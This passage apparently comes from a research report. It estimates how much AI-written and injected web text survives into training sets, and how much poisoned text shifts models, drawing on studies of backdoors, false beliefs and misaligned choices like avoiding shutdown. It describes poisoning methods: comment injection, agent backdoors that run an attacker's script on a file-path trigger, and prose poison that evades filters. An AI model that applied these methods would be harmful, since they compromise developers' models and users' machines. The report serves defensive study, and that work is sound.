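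Such errors matter little for a survey if researchers can estimate how often they happen. Pages from before ChatGPT can be used to estimate the false-alarm rate, since nearly every page a detector flags there must be human-written. Open Pangram flagged about 1% of such pages in the Pew sample. With the different cut-off that Visokay and colleagues used, the detector's false-alarm rate was 4.5% on English-only pages and 28.5% on pages that mix English with another language. They subtract these false alarms statistically, but their correction has weaknesses. Open Pangram caught only 36% of AI text in a multilingual test, and more than half of the non-English pages were in languages that none of the test sets covered. The team added Binoculars as a second detector for English, but it did barely better than chance on real web pages, so the estimate depends mostly on Open Pangram.

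It is harder to tell whether an individual page is machine-written than to estimate the overall share. Pew Research Center also ran 62,370 pages through a commercial Pangram model, and the two models agreed on 96% of them. They would have agreed on about 90% by chance, however, because most pages are human-written.

Text from newer models is also harder to detect. He and Govindan could identify sites from Wix's AI website builder in 2025, but after Wix overhauled it in September 2026, their system missed all 67 sites they made with the new version. It also missed every test site written by GPT-6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5. Pangram's commercial detector recognised all the new Wix sites, but at more than 300 times the cost. He and Govindan therefore treat their 20.9% as a lower bound. Cost also gives a developer that screens billions of pages a reason to choose a cheap detector, which would miss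 the same text.

No detector can tell how a page came to be published. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) points out that a person may use AI to outline, draft, rewrite or edit an article. Visokay and colleagues count all AI-edited text as AI-generated. A nurse's blog post tidied up by ChatGPT could get the same score as a wiki post that an agent published without being asked. So none of the surveys estimates how much of the web autonomous agents have written.

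### Direct evidence on autonomous agents

The best-documented cases, the German programming wiki and Moltbook, are small compared with the web. Even if Common Crawl had captured each of the 232,000 posts from Moltbook's first 12 days as a separate page, they would make up only about 0.01% of its September 2026 crawl. People seem to have started many of Moltbook's agents, so its output is not a reliable measure of what agents publish on their own initiative.

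Commercial sites may be a larger source of text that no person has approved. He and Govindan found 18 sites, on subjects such as recipes and home life, that shared one advertising account. Each site attributed all its articles to a single invented author with an AI-generated portrait. Together the sites held over 290,000 posts, more than Moltbook accumulated in those 12 days. On another site, every car-maintenance guide written since ChatGPT's release began with a stray formatting marker of the kind chatbots put before code. Anyone who read the guides before publication would probably have deleted it.

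These sites show that publishing has been automated, but not that AI agents decide for themselves what to publish. Someone chose the subjects and collects the advertising money. Nearly 80% of the mostly machine-written sites in He and Govindan's Common Crawl sample had a clear financial motive, compared with 60% of other sites, which suggests that most of this text was published for profit. The pages would affect a model trained on them whatever the motive, but the motive helps predict what they contain. Advertising sites are more likely to fill a corpus with repetitive articles about eggs than with advice on evading human monitors.

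The surveys are also poorly suited to finding the kind of text agents are known to produce. Visokay and colleagues exclude short pages, and Common Crawl misses many large social platforms. When a survey does include a long comment thread, the detector gives the whole page one score, so a few agent posts among many human ones could go unnoticed.

### The "one in six" figure

In September 2026, Sina's *AI正在撕裂互联网，AI现在只能吃垃圾食品*, a Chinese news item citing Forbes China, reported that AI had generated one in six of the websites AI crawlers collect. It credited the finding to Northwestern University. The original study measured something else, so the figure is not a direct measurement of what developers gather for training.

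Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, put 712 English questions about politics, health and the environment to four chatbots that search the web (ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity). Pangram classified about 16% of the pages cited in the answers as AI-generated. This figure can't be used as an estimate of the machine-written share of a training crawl, because a search system picks pages that seem relevant to a question, whereas a training crawler collects pages in bulk. It is more relevant to what models read when they search the web.

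McKay and Spina (2026) had described the finding correctly three days before the Sina item was published. They wrote in an English-language article, *AI is eating website traffic, websites are blocking AI*, that one in six sources used by AI search tools is an AI-generated website. They also argued that the problem will get worse as good sites block crawlers, leaving AI companies to train on poorer text, much of it AI-generated.

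### What remains when publishers block crawlers

*terms.txt* (2026) recounts that between April 2023 and April 2024, robots.txt restrictions on AI crawlers grew from almost nothing to cover more than 5% of the tokens in several AI training corpora, and more than a quarter of the tokens from the most actively maintained domains. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) reports that the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default in July 2025, and that over the next six months nearly seven times as many websites blocked AI crawlers as blocked search crawlers.

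Blocking is more common among major sources of training text and reputable news outlets. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) cites an audit that found restrictive rules on 26.5% of the 2,000 domains that supplied the most training text, but on only 3.4% of a random sample. It also cites a comparison of news sites in which 60.0% of reputable outlets blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites.

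Whether this raises the machine-written share of the remaining web is a matter of arithmetic. Let P be the machine-written share of all pages, w the share of pages that withdraw, and a the machine-written share of the pages that withdraw. The share among the remaining pages is then:

P′ = (P − wa) / (1 − w)

When sites withdraw from the crawl, the proportion of remaining pages that contain AI text rises if those sites have less of it than average, as well-known sites do. Visokay and colleagues sorted domains into six tiers by how central they are in the web's link network. The most central tier, which includes Harvard and the Financial Times, holds 2.7% of pages, of which 11.6% contain AI text. If the whole tier withdrew, the proportion among the remaining pages would rise only from 24% to 24.3%. Even if only the least central tier remained, which is mostly small businesses, local organisations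 and personal pages, the proportion would be 27.5%.

On the more pessimistic assumption that the withdrawn pages contain no AI text, the machine-written share would rise to 25.3% if 5% of pages were withdrawn and to 32% if a quarter were. The second case would add 8 percentage points, about as much as the spread of AI writing now adds in a year.

The historical record also suggests that blocking has had a small effect. The machine-written share has risen 21.7 points since December 2021. Visokay and colleagues attribute 15.7 of those points to AI text becoming more common within the two least central tiers, and only 1.4 to those tiers making up more of the crawl. If central sites had left in large numbers, the second figure should be larger. This test can't detect good sites leaving while worse ones in the same tier stay. McKay and Spina are therefore right that blocking raises the machine-written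 share, but it explains little of the rise so far.

Blocking could matter more within a single subject. In a hypothetical collection of 100 equally sized news sites, 90 are reputable and 10 spread misinformation. If sites block a developer's crawler at the rates found for news sites, including 60% for reputable ones, 36 reputable sites and about 9 misinformation sites remain, and the misinformation share rises from 10% to 20%. That is a worst case, because the 60% includes outlets that block only one crawler, which may belong to a different developer. Misinformation also isn't always machine-written. But what a model learns about current events may depend more on the balance of sources within news than on the average for the whole web.

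A ban in robots.txt doesn't always keep a publisher's text away from AI companies. *terms.txt* notes that Cloudflare has documented the AI search company Perplexity using undeclared crawlers to fetch pages from sites that had shut out its official one. UC San Diego's *How can visual artists protect their work from AI crawlers?* reports that Vox Media and The Atlantic lifted their bans after signing licensing deals, and that the number of sites allowing AI crawlers is growing. Some of the sites that allow them are popular sources of right-wing misinformation, and researchers suspect that their operators may want language models to absorb what they publish.

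## How much injected text survives into a training set

Developers discard nearly all of the pages they crawl, so the machine-written share of the web doesn't show how much polluted text reaches a model. To find out, some researchers insert test passages into copies of crawled pages and run the copies through a real data pipeline. Others search web archives, filtered datasets and finished models for text with a known source, such as state propaganda.

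### A simulation with comment sections

Graf and colleagues built HalfLife, a simulation that estimates the inclusion probability by measuring each of its three factors. They applied it to comment sections, where an outsider can add text to someone else's page.

The team scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl release and found comments on 3.4% of them. In the stored copies, they replaced real comments with test comments averaging about 38 words, then ran the text extraction program that Olmo 3's developers had used. The test comment survived extraction in 71.9% of cases. The extracted pages then went through Olmo 3's filters:

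| Stage | Share that passes | Share of all pages remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Test comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| Page passes simple rules on length, symbols and repetition | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| Page passes checks for English | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| Page scores high enough for quality | 47.1% | 0.13% |

The three filters together let through 5.5% of the pages that reached them, which gives:

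P(include) = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or about 0.13%

This is the chance for a page picked at random, and most such pages are ruled out from the start because they have no comments. For a comment already on a page, the chance is 0.719 × 0.055, or about 4%, which is the better estimate for comments that agents have already posted.

Olmo 3's filters score whole pages, so whether a short comment survives depends mostly on the article above it. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, which Graf and colleagues don't consider significantly different from 5.5%. They also had GPT-4.1 revise test comments over several rounds, with feedback on earlier attempts, but survival did not improve significantly. Poisoners who test their drafts against public filters may therefore gain less than feared. But these filters also can't remove a bad comment from a page they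 keep.

About 11.6% of comment pages passed both the simple rules and the English checks (28.8% × 40.4%), slightly below the 15.4% pass rate for all the documents that Ettinger and colleagues started with. Deduplication had no effect in the simulation, although it removed three quarters of the remaining documents for Olmo 3. This is probably because the simulation sampled a single crawl, while Olmo 3 drew on 104, which contain many copies of the same pages. Deduplication across crawls would remove extra copies of a comment but usually leave one.

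### How to read the 0.13%

Graf and colleagues compare their estimate with Wikipedia, which some earlier poisoning research targeted and which supplies 0.067% of the documents in Olmo 3's data pool. Comment sections could affect about twice as many documents, or 0.13%. To reach that share, someone would have to comment on every page that has a comment section, about 74 million pages in a crawl of 2.17 billion.

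The 0.13% is a share of all crawled pages, while the 0.067% is a share of the documents left after cleaning. If comment pages survive cleaning about as often as other pages, a campaign on that scale would put its text into roughly 2% of the remaining documents. Each comment would be about 50 tokens, in documents that average around 840, so the comments would make up about 0.1% of the tokens, compared with 0.04% for Wikipedia.

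The estimate also assumes that the comment gets onto the page and stays there until the crawler visits. Graf and colleagues posted nothing on live websites, to avoid harming them. They confirmed on private test sites that posted comments appear in the extracted text, but private sites have no moderators and may lack the bot protections that real ones use. In their breakdown of comment platforms, only about 23% of pages with comments accept them from visitors without an account. Counting only those pages would lower the inclusion probability from 0.13% to about 0.03%. This adjustment is rough, because the page counts in the breakdown don't match those in the main sample.

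Even the lower figure doesn't rule out an attack. Graf and colleagues estimate that an attacker would have to try to inject text into 100,000 to a million pages to place 250 documents, the number earlier work found sufficient for a backdoor. At an inclusion probability of 0.03%, the attacker would need to try about 830,000 pages.

### Why advertisements don't get in

Advertisers can also put text on other people's pages, but HalfLife suggests that almost none of it reaches a training set. Graf and colleagues studied programmatic advertisements, which an automated auction selects while a page loads in the reader's browser. Common Crawl stores the page before any auction takes place. Of more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 stored pages, about 93% were empty placeholders, and none contained a text advertisement.

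A crawler that runs a page's scripts, as a browser does, would hardly do better. When the team loaded 10,000 of the pages this way, most ad slots filled, but about three quarters of the ad units were frames from another website, whose contents browsers keep separate from the page's own text. Another 5.6% contained readable text, but on inspection this was Google's automatic topic suggestions or stray code, and advertisers had written none of it. These results don't cover sponsored articles, which the team left out because the site's owner chooses or approves them.

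### State propaganda in Common Crawl

A simulation can't show whether anyone's text has reached a real model. DFRLab looked for real cases by searching Common Crawl for material from known influence operations and testing whether a model could recite it. The model was Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model that hasn't been post-trained into a chatbot. The researchers gave it an article's opening sentence and checked whether it continued in the article's own words.

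The Pravda network is a collection of pro-Kremlin websites that use AI tools to publish huge numbers of articles. Earlier investigations had found the network's claims in chatbots' search results, but DFRLab wanted to know whether those claims could also enter training data. Common Crawl's entire archive held 37 articles from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

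The site was growing much faster than the archived part of it. This is likely because, according to Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the crawler generally archives a random subset of a website, even when the site gives crawlers a list of its pages, as Pravda's does.

Forty thousand pages equal about 20 in every million pages of a single monthly crawl. DFRLab nevertheless expects them to skew future models' answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy, on which there may be little other text. This is a forecast, because Llama's training data ends in December 2023, before most of the Pravda pages existed.

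DFRLab could test Llama on older material. The model reproduced almost word for word a January 2023 article in which RT, the Russian state broadcaster, promoted a false story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times that year. But DFRLab could not get Llama to reproduce anything from Reliable Russian News, a site run by the Russian influence operation Doppelgänger, even though Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of the site's pages in 2023.

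DFRLab concludes that archiving a page doesn't guarantee that a model trains on it. That is surely true, but the failed test is weak evidence for it, because models learn from far more text than they can recite. Meta may have filtered the site out, or Llama may have trained on the articles without memorizing their wording. The successful test strongly suggests that Llama trained on the text of the RT article, but the text may have come from another website that copied the article.

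### Pages that crawlers store without their text

Glassbridge is a network of Chinese public relations firms that distribute state media content under other names. Common Crawl has indexed many of its websites but captured little of what they publish. The sites load each article with JavaScript, which Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run, so the crawler stores a nearly empty page. DFRLab checked several of the stored pages and found no article text, and Llama reproduced none of the articles' text.

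The same network also hosts paid press releases, which don't depend on JavaScript. Llama reproduced one almost word for word, a 2023 announcement by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN about a documentary on the Iraq War. It could also supply the phone number and web address of a public relations firm linked to the network. Press releases usually appear on many sites at once, so Meta may have collected the text elsewhere. Even so, the contrast suggests that whether text gets into a training set can depend more on how a site is built than on how much an operation publishes.

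### What remains in filtered datasets

Filtered datasets provide more direct evidence of survival than an archive or a single model's memory. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched FineWeb, a large open collection of Common Crawl pages that have passed filtering and deduplication. State media supplied 0.2% to 0.6% of the English pages in each crawl. That category includes independent public broadcasters such as the BBC, so much of this text is neither propaganda nor pollution.

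Outlets under government editorial control supplied 39% of the English state media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. Li and colleagues attribute the steep rise since late 2024 to independent outlets blocking crawlers. Over the whole period, though, state media's share of all English pages fell from 0.36% to 0.19%, so the controlled outlets' share rose only from about 0.14% to 0.18%.

The shares are much higher in some languages with little text online. State media account for 17.8% of Uyghur pages and 7.8% of Belarusian ones, and in both languages controlled outlets supply almost 60% of that material. An average for the whole corpus would not show how concentrated state media are in these languages.

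Blocking the outlets' own websites would miss much of what they write, because other sites repeat it. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, compared the Chinese part of CulturaX, another open dataset derived from Common Crawl, with about 730,000 articles that the Chinese state had scripted or promoted. They found that 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese text, shared long sequences of words with those articles, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Only 12% of these matches came from a known government or news domain. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, 3% to 24% matched.

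Some of this text has probably reached closed models as well. Waight and colleagues gave commercial models the first half of phrases distinctive of state-coordinated media, and the models completed 3% to almost 10% of them. The models completed common phrases from the general Chinese web no more often than these.

Filtering for quality doesn't necessarily help. In *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi searched NVIDIA's training dataset Nemotron for documents matching Pravda-related domains. The part that NVIDIA rates as high quality contained 30 matching documents per million, compared with 2 per million in the low-quality part. Some of these may be harmless, since mainstream newspapers in Ukraine and Slovakia also have "Pravda" in their names. Brandizzi estimates that only 2.68% of the matching documents in Common Crawl were hardcore propaganda. The result is evidence that quality filters favour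 fluent news writing, but weaker evidence that they let in large amounts of disinformation.

### How other developers' pipelines may differ

HalfLife tested only Olmo 3's filters, and DFRLab tested a single model that was already about two generations old. The leading developers may remove more of the polluted text than these studies suggest. For example, they could strip comment sections from pages before filtering, as Graf and colleagues propose, which would bring a comment's chance of inclusion close to zero. Some have models rewrite web pages, which removes only some kinds of injected text.

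The Latvian company Tilde went further than Olmo 3's developers to keep out propaganda. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company first blocked web domains linked to propaganda. The team still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the remaining Russian text, so it sorted the documents into 200 topics and deleted those with keywords about geopolitics, history, war or LGBT issues. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents, presumably including plenty of ordinary history. A developer that wants its model to know about world affairs might not accept that loss.

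Other developers may also collect text that Common Crawl misses. *The rise of the AI crawler*, a study by the web hosting company Vercel, found that Google's crawler ran JavaScript but OpenAI's and Anthropic's did not. So Google could have collected Glassbridge articles that Common Crawl stored as empty pages.

Website owners also block some crawlers more than others. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) reports that 10.6% of the million most popular websites fully blocked OpenAI's crawler, compared with 9.5% for Common Crawl's and 9.1% for Anthropic's. These differences are small, but some news publishers admit only one AI company's crawler, under a licensing deal. That company's crawl would contain more professional journalism to counterbalance propaganda.

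HalfLife's calculation ends with the finished corpus, but a model may not train on everything in it. A developer that uses less web text can leave out some pages that passed its filters. Microsoft, for example, left out almost half of its general web text when it trained MAI-Base-1. If Microsoft's filters let comments through at the rate Graf and colleagues measured, this would cut the chance of the model training on an existing comment from about 4% to about 2%. That reduction is much smaller than the fall in the web's share since GPT-3 might suggest.

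## How much polluted text it takes to change a model

The reassuring argument's second premise is that the harm from pollution depends on the web's share of training data. Researchers have tested all four kinds of harm in controlled experiments, but only on models with up to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), far smaller than the leading commercial models. For simple backdoors, the number of polluted documents matters much more than their share. The evidence on the other harms is less settled, partly because most researchers set the amount of polluted text as a share of the training data and didn't vary count and share separately.

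### Simple backdoors

In *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% were poisoned. The poisoned documents imitated chats between a user and an assistant. Three of the four attacks were backdoors, meant to make the model respond to a trigger by writing gibberish, repeating its instructions (which can contain private information) or complying with a harmful request. The fourth had no trigger and aimed to instil false beliefs.

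After pretraining, the team turned the models into chatbots with supervised fine-tuning and preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. All the attacks except the harmful-request backdoor still had a measurable effect afterwards. The gibberish backdoor still worked when the team cut the poisoned share of the text to 0.001%, or one token in 100,000, but didn't clearly work at 0.0001%. Because every model trained on the same amount of text, a smaller share always meant fewer poisoned documents, so the experiment can't show whether the share or the number of documents mattered.

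Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether a backdoor depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the training text. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. The largest models therefore trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The team added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each corpus. Each contained a snippet of ordinary text, a trigger and a run of random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, although those 250 made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the smallest model and only 0.00016% for the largest.

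One objection is that larger models learn more from each example, which could hide a real benefit from dilution. The best check is to vary the amount of clean text while holding the model's size fixed. Souly and colleagues did this for their two smaller sizes, using half and double the usual amount, and the results were again similar, though this covers only a fourfold range. When they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, they raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000, and the attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. A developer who lowers the web's share by adding code or synthetic text is diluting any poisoned text in the same way, and these results suggest that this would give little protection against a simple backdoor.

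The two studies also agree more closely than their units suggest. The poisoned documents of Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens, so the backdoor failed with about 168,000 poisoned tokens and worked with 420,000. The lowest dose Zhang and colleagues used was 100,000 tokens, and the next was a million. Both results fit a threshold of a few hundred thousand tokens, even though the teams used different documents and Zhang and colleagues tested after post-training.

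Clean text may still help if a model trains on it after the polluted text. Souly and colleagues taught a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German in response to a trigger, then continued training it on clean data alone, and the backdoor slowly weakened. How fast it weakened depended on how they had spaced the poisoned text, and they couldn't explain why.

Adding clean data can sometimes strengthen the effect of poisoned data. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes fine-tuning experiments in which adding clean examples to 600 poisoned ones made a planted persona appear more often. With the training set held at 5,000 examples, the persona was most common when an intermediate fraction was poisoned. In a set of about 20,600 examples, cutting the poisoned ones from 600 to 100 reduced how often the persona appeared from 77.3% of the time to 7.7%. The kind of clean data also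 mattered, since the persona almost never appeared when the clean examples were general instructions. These fine-tuning sets were small, so the results are weak evidence of how adding trillions of tokens of code would change the effect of polluted web text, but they are a reason not to assume that extra clean data is always harmless.

Backdoor results mostly concern deliberate poisoning. Agents that post for other reasons are unlikely to write 250 documents that all pair the same odd phrase with the same behaviour.

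### Backdoors that run commands

It is easy to teach a model to produce gibberish. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to teach a more dangerous behaviour. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then turned them into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The backdoor was meant to make an agent download and run a script from the attacker's server when it encountered a trigger. One trigger was a string of rare characters, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on a victim's machine.

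When poison made up 0.1% of 100 billion tokens, the 4-billion-parameter agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts containing such a path. On a single attempt, it ran the command about half the time. With the rare string, the figure over 32 attempts was 10.5%.

The poison worked better as ordinary prose than as fake conversations. The prose documents stated the rule as a fact, for example in a note about a software update, while the conversations showed an assistant obeying the trigger. For file paths, the success rate was 92.7% with prose and 3.2% with conversations. This makes the poison harder to filter, since a technical note looks less suspicious than a transcript of an attack. Ordinary testing would not reveal the problem either, because the poisoned models scored about the same as clean ones on standard benchmarks.

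At lower doses the backdoor nearly disappeared. The results for the rare string, after all stages of training, were:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned documents | Poison share | Success in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 100 billion | About 500,000 | 0.1% | 10.5% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 50,000 | 0.025% | 20.8% |
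| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 50,000 | 0.07% | 0.6% |

The file-path trigger also failed at low doses, and with 250 poisoned documents neither trigger worked in any model the team tried. So 250 documents is not a general threshold for backdoors, and making a model take a harmful action seems to require far more poisoned documents than making it produce gibberish.

Neither the number of polluted documents nor their share of the training text explains the success rates in the table well. The same 50,000 documents gave rates of 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8%, with the highest at the middle share. Much of this variation may be chance, because every row but the first reports a single training run. The first row averages three runs that differed only in their random starting conditions, and their rates ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%. Hu and colleagues do find that the success rate rises with model size when the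 share is fixed at 0.1%.

### False beliefs

Graf and colleagues tested whether comments like those in their simulation would change which brands a model prefers. They trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text and added passages that favoured one brand over another: Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. They then compared the probability each model gave to completions favouring each brand. An unpoisoned 1.3-billion-parameter model preferred the attacker's brand 52.5% of the time. This rose to 63.7% when poison made up 0.001% of tokens, 71.2% at 0.01%, and 71.5% at 0.1%.

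The team set its doses as shares, but the results can also be sorted by quantity. Each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so a given share means about eleven times as much poison for the 709-million-parameter model as for the 65-million one:

| Poisoned tokens (approx.) | Parameters | Poison share | Shift towards the attacker's brand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26,000 | 65 million | 0.001% | 3.0 points |
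| 260,000 | 65 million | 0.01% | 9.5 points |
| 280,000 | 709 million | 0.001% | 11.1 points |
| 2.6 million | 65 million | 0.1% | 18.6 points |
| 2.8 million | 709 million | 0.01% | 17.6 points |
| 28 million | 709 million | 0.1% | 20.7 points |

Similar quantities of poison produced similar shifts, even when the poison's share of the training data differed tenfold. Some other pairs matched less closely. For example, about 600,000 poisoned tokens moved the 150-million-parameter model by 16.0 points, while 520,000 moved the 1.3-billion one by 11.2. Still, the pattern suggests that false beliefs, like simple backdoors, depend more on the quantity of poison than on its share, at least before post-training. The objection that larger models learn faster applies here too, and Graf and colleagues didn't vary the amount of clean text for a model of fixed size.

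Their poison was also very repetitive, with only 40 distinct passages in each run. If a passage is about 50 tokens long, the 1.3-billion-parameter model was trained on each one roughly 260 times even at the lowest dose. A real campaign would probably vary its wording more, which could make the belief more general or just slower to learn.

Experiments that add false facts to a finished model usually measure the amount of false text in documents. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that a model typically starts to believe a false fact after training on 2,000 to 10,000 generated documents of about 500 tokens each, and that implausible facts need more. Variety also matters for implausible facts. Belief in one fell from 80% to 50% when the number of distinct documents was cut from 40,000 to 2,000 but the total amount of training stayed the same. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the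 prompt?* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model's rate of belief rose from 0.08 with one document per fact to 0.28 with 100, but only to 0.32 with 500.

A similar amount of text can shift a model's political attitudes. *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses* reports that, after further pretraining on 6,400 documents scripted by the Chinese state, a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model answered questions asked in Chinese about China more favourably to the government than the original model did in roughly 80% of comparisons. General Chinese web text also made the answers more favourable, though less so, so the scripted documents don't account for the whole change. Some of the effect carried over to other languages, especially those with similar writing systems, such as Japanese.

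In all three studies, the bad documents were concentrated at the end of training, whereas a polluted crawl would scatter them among trillions of other tokens. Changing a model during pretraining would probably take more documents than these studies suggest. They do show that a few thousand documents can be enough when they are mixed with little other text.

### How a model tends to act

*Alignment Pretraining* tests whether text about AI changes how a model expects an AI to behave. It compares four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. One version used ordinary web text, and another used the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two used the ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations in one version and behaving well in the other.

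The team then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as avoiding shutdown or hiding information from developers. It had written the synthetic documents around one set of scenarios and held back another set, based on textbooks, to see whether the effect would generalise:

| Training text | Misaligned choices, scenarios covered by the synthetic documents | Misaligned choices, held-back scenarios |
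|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The roughly 5 billion tokens of bad documents in the main pretraining stage raised the misaligned share by only six points, and did not raise it at all on the held-back scenarios. The 232,000 posts from Moltbook's first 12 days would total about 0.2 billion tokens even if each were 1,000 tokens long. On this evidence, a modest amount of agent-written text is unlikely to change a model's behaviour much.

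The synthetic documents might have had more influence, though, on a model that knew less about dangerous AI. Ordinary web text already contains many stories on the subject, and the filter flagged about 9% of the corpus as related to AI or to hostile non-human minds. The synthetic documents increased the amount of such text by about a ninth.

It remains unknown whether a model's tendencies depend on the number of examples or on their share of the training text, because the team used a single dose for most of its comparisons and trained every model on roughly the same amount of text. The balance between good and bad examples in text about AI may matter most. If a developer uses less web text of every kind, both shrink together and the balance stays the same.

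The team changed the base model more by adding synthetic documents only near the end of training than by spreading ten times as many throughout. Mid-training is therefore a sensitive point. A developer that takes most of its pretraining data from code could lose some of the protection it expected if it puts a few polluted web pages into mid-training.

### General quality

The reassuring argument fits a general loss of quality better than it fits the other harms. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a fraction of the training tokens and tested the models on clean text. Their measure was perplexity, which is higher when a model finds text harder to predict. The proportional increase in perplexity, Δ, followed a power law in the poison share ε:

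Δ(ε) = P(poisoned) / P(clean) − 1 ≈ C × εᵃ

Here C and a are constants fitted to the results. The exponent a determines how much dilution helps. If a is 1, halving the polluted share halves the damage, and if a is 2, it cuts the damage to a quarter.

In a simple theory the exponent would be 2. Training brings a model's error to a minimum, and a small amount of poison then moves the model away from that minimum by a distance proportional to ε. Because the error is nearly flat around the minimum, it rises only with the square of that distance. Halder and colleagues instead found exponents that were not whole numbers and that changed with model size and training time.

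They explain this with a simplified model in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the useful information. Suppose the chance of an example larger than t falls as t to the power −q. The exponent relating damage to the polluted share is then q/(q + 2) when data is limited relative to the number of parameters, and 2 − 2/q when data is plentiful. With q = 4, these exponents are about 0.67 and 1.5. Cutting the polluted share 5.5-fold, the same factor as the fall in web share between GPT-3 and MAI-Base-1, would reduce the damage about 3-fold when data is limited and 13-fold when it is plentiful.

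Either way, less pollution per token means less damage. But corrupted tokens are a crude stand-in for agents' posts, most of which are readable and some useful. The experiments also used larger doses than the backdoor studies, so the curve may not hold at a few polluted documents in a million.

### What post-training removes

People use a model only after post-training, which may weaken what it learned from polluted text. Graf and colleagues found that fine-tuning their models on clean conversations removed most of the shift in beliefs about brands. At the highest dose of polluted text, the 65-million-parameter model kept about 40% of the shift, while the two largest models kept less than 15%.

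The benefit of a lower dose also shrank after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, cutting the poison from 0.1% to 0.001% of tokens reduced the shift in the 1.3-billion-parameter model from 19.0 to 11.2 points. Afterwards, the shifts were 2.6 and 2.3 points. A difference that small may be noise, but the results suggest that fine-tuning protected this model more than a hundredfold cut in polluted text did.

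Zhang and colleagues found a more persistent bias than Graf and colleagues did. Polluted text made up 0.1% of their training data and covered 100 comparisons, half about products and half about facts, with roughly a million tokens for each. After both fine-tuning and preference training, the models still favoured the attacker's answers, including the false claim that California is larger than Texas. Their larger models and different post-training data may explain why more of the bias survived.

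A false claim may still affect a model's judgement after the model stops repeating it, and a test that looks only for the original false sentence would miss this damage. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) trained models on Facebook posts that said 183 people had been charged with deliberately lighting fires, when the true number was 24. As training continued, the models gave the false number less often, in 3 of 48 replies instead of 22. Yet when the paper compared their answers with thresholds of 50 and 100, wrong outcomes rose from 78 to 86 out of 96. The models had mostly stopped repeating the exact false number but still overestimated the number of charges. When the training data included corrections, 48 of the 96 final outcomes were wrong, so accurate text on the same subject reduced the problem but didn't fix it.

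Backdoors survive post-training better than beliefs do. In Hu and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter agents, the file-path trigger worked 92.0% of the time after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. Backdoors also survived better in larger models, the reverse of what Graf and colleagues found for beliefs. A plausible reason is that ordinary conversations train a model to answer questions in a balanced way, but the trigger never appears in clean post-training data, so nothing there contradicts the rule the model learned about it.

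Poisoning doesn't always persist, as the failed harmful-request attack shows. After safety training, the poisoned models still reacted to the trigger, but often with incoherent text instead of the dangerous instructions the attacker wanted. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their 250-document backdoor survives realistic post-training, so that figure, the best known in this debate, applies to models that nobody would release without further training.

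Post-training also reversed the effect of the bad documents in *Alignment Pretraining*. After fine-tuning and preference training, the model trained on documents about badly behaved AI chose misaligned actions less often than the one trained on ordinary web text. The paper suggests that a model with a clearer idea of bad behaviour may be easier to train away from it. But bad documents added late in training left a lasting increase in misaligned choices. The good documents also had a lasting effect. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on them chose misaligned actions 9% of the time, against 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

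Leading developers do far more post-training than any of these teams did. That extra training could remove more of the pollution, but Hu and colleagues' results give little reason to expect it to remove a hidden backdoor by accident.

### Whether good documents can offset bad ones

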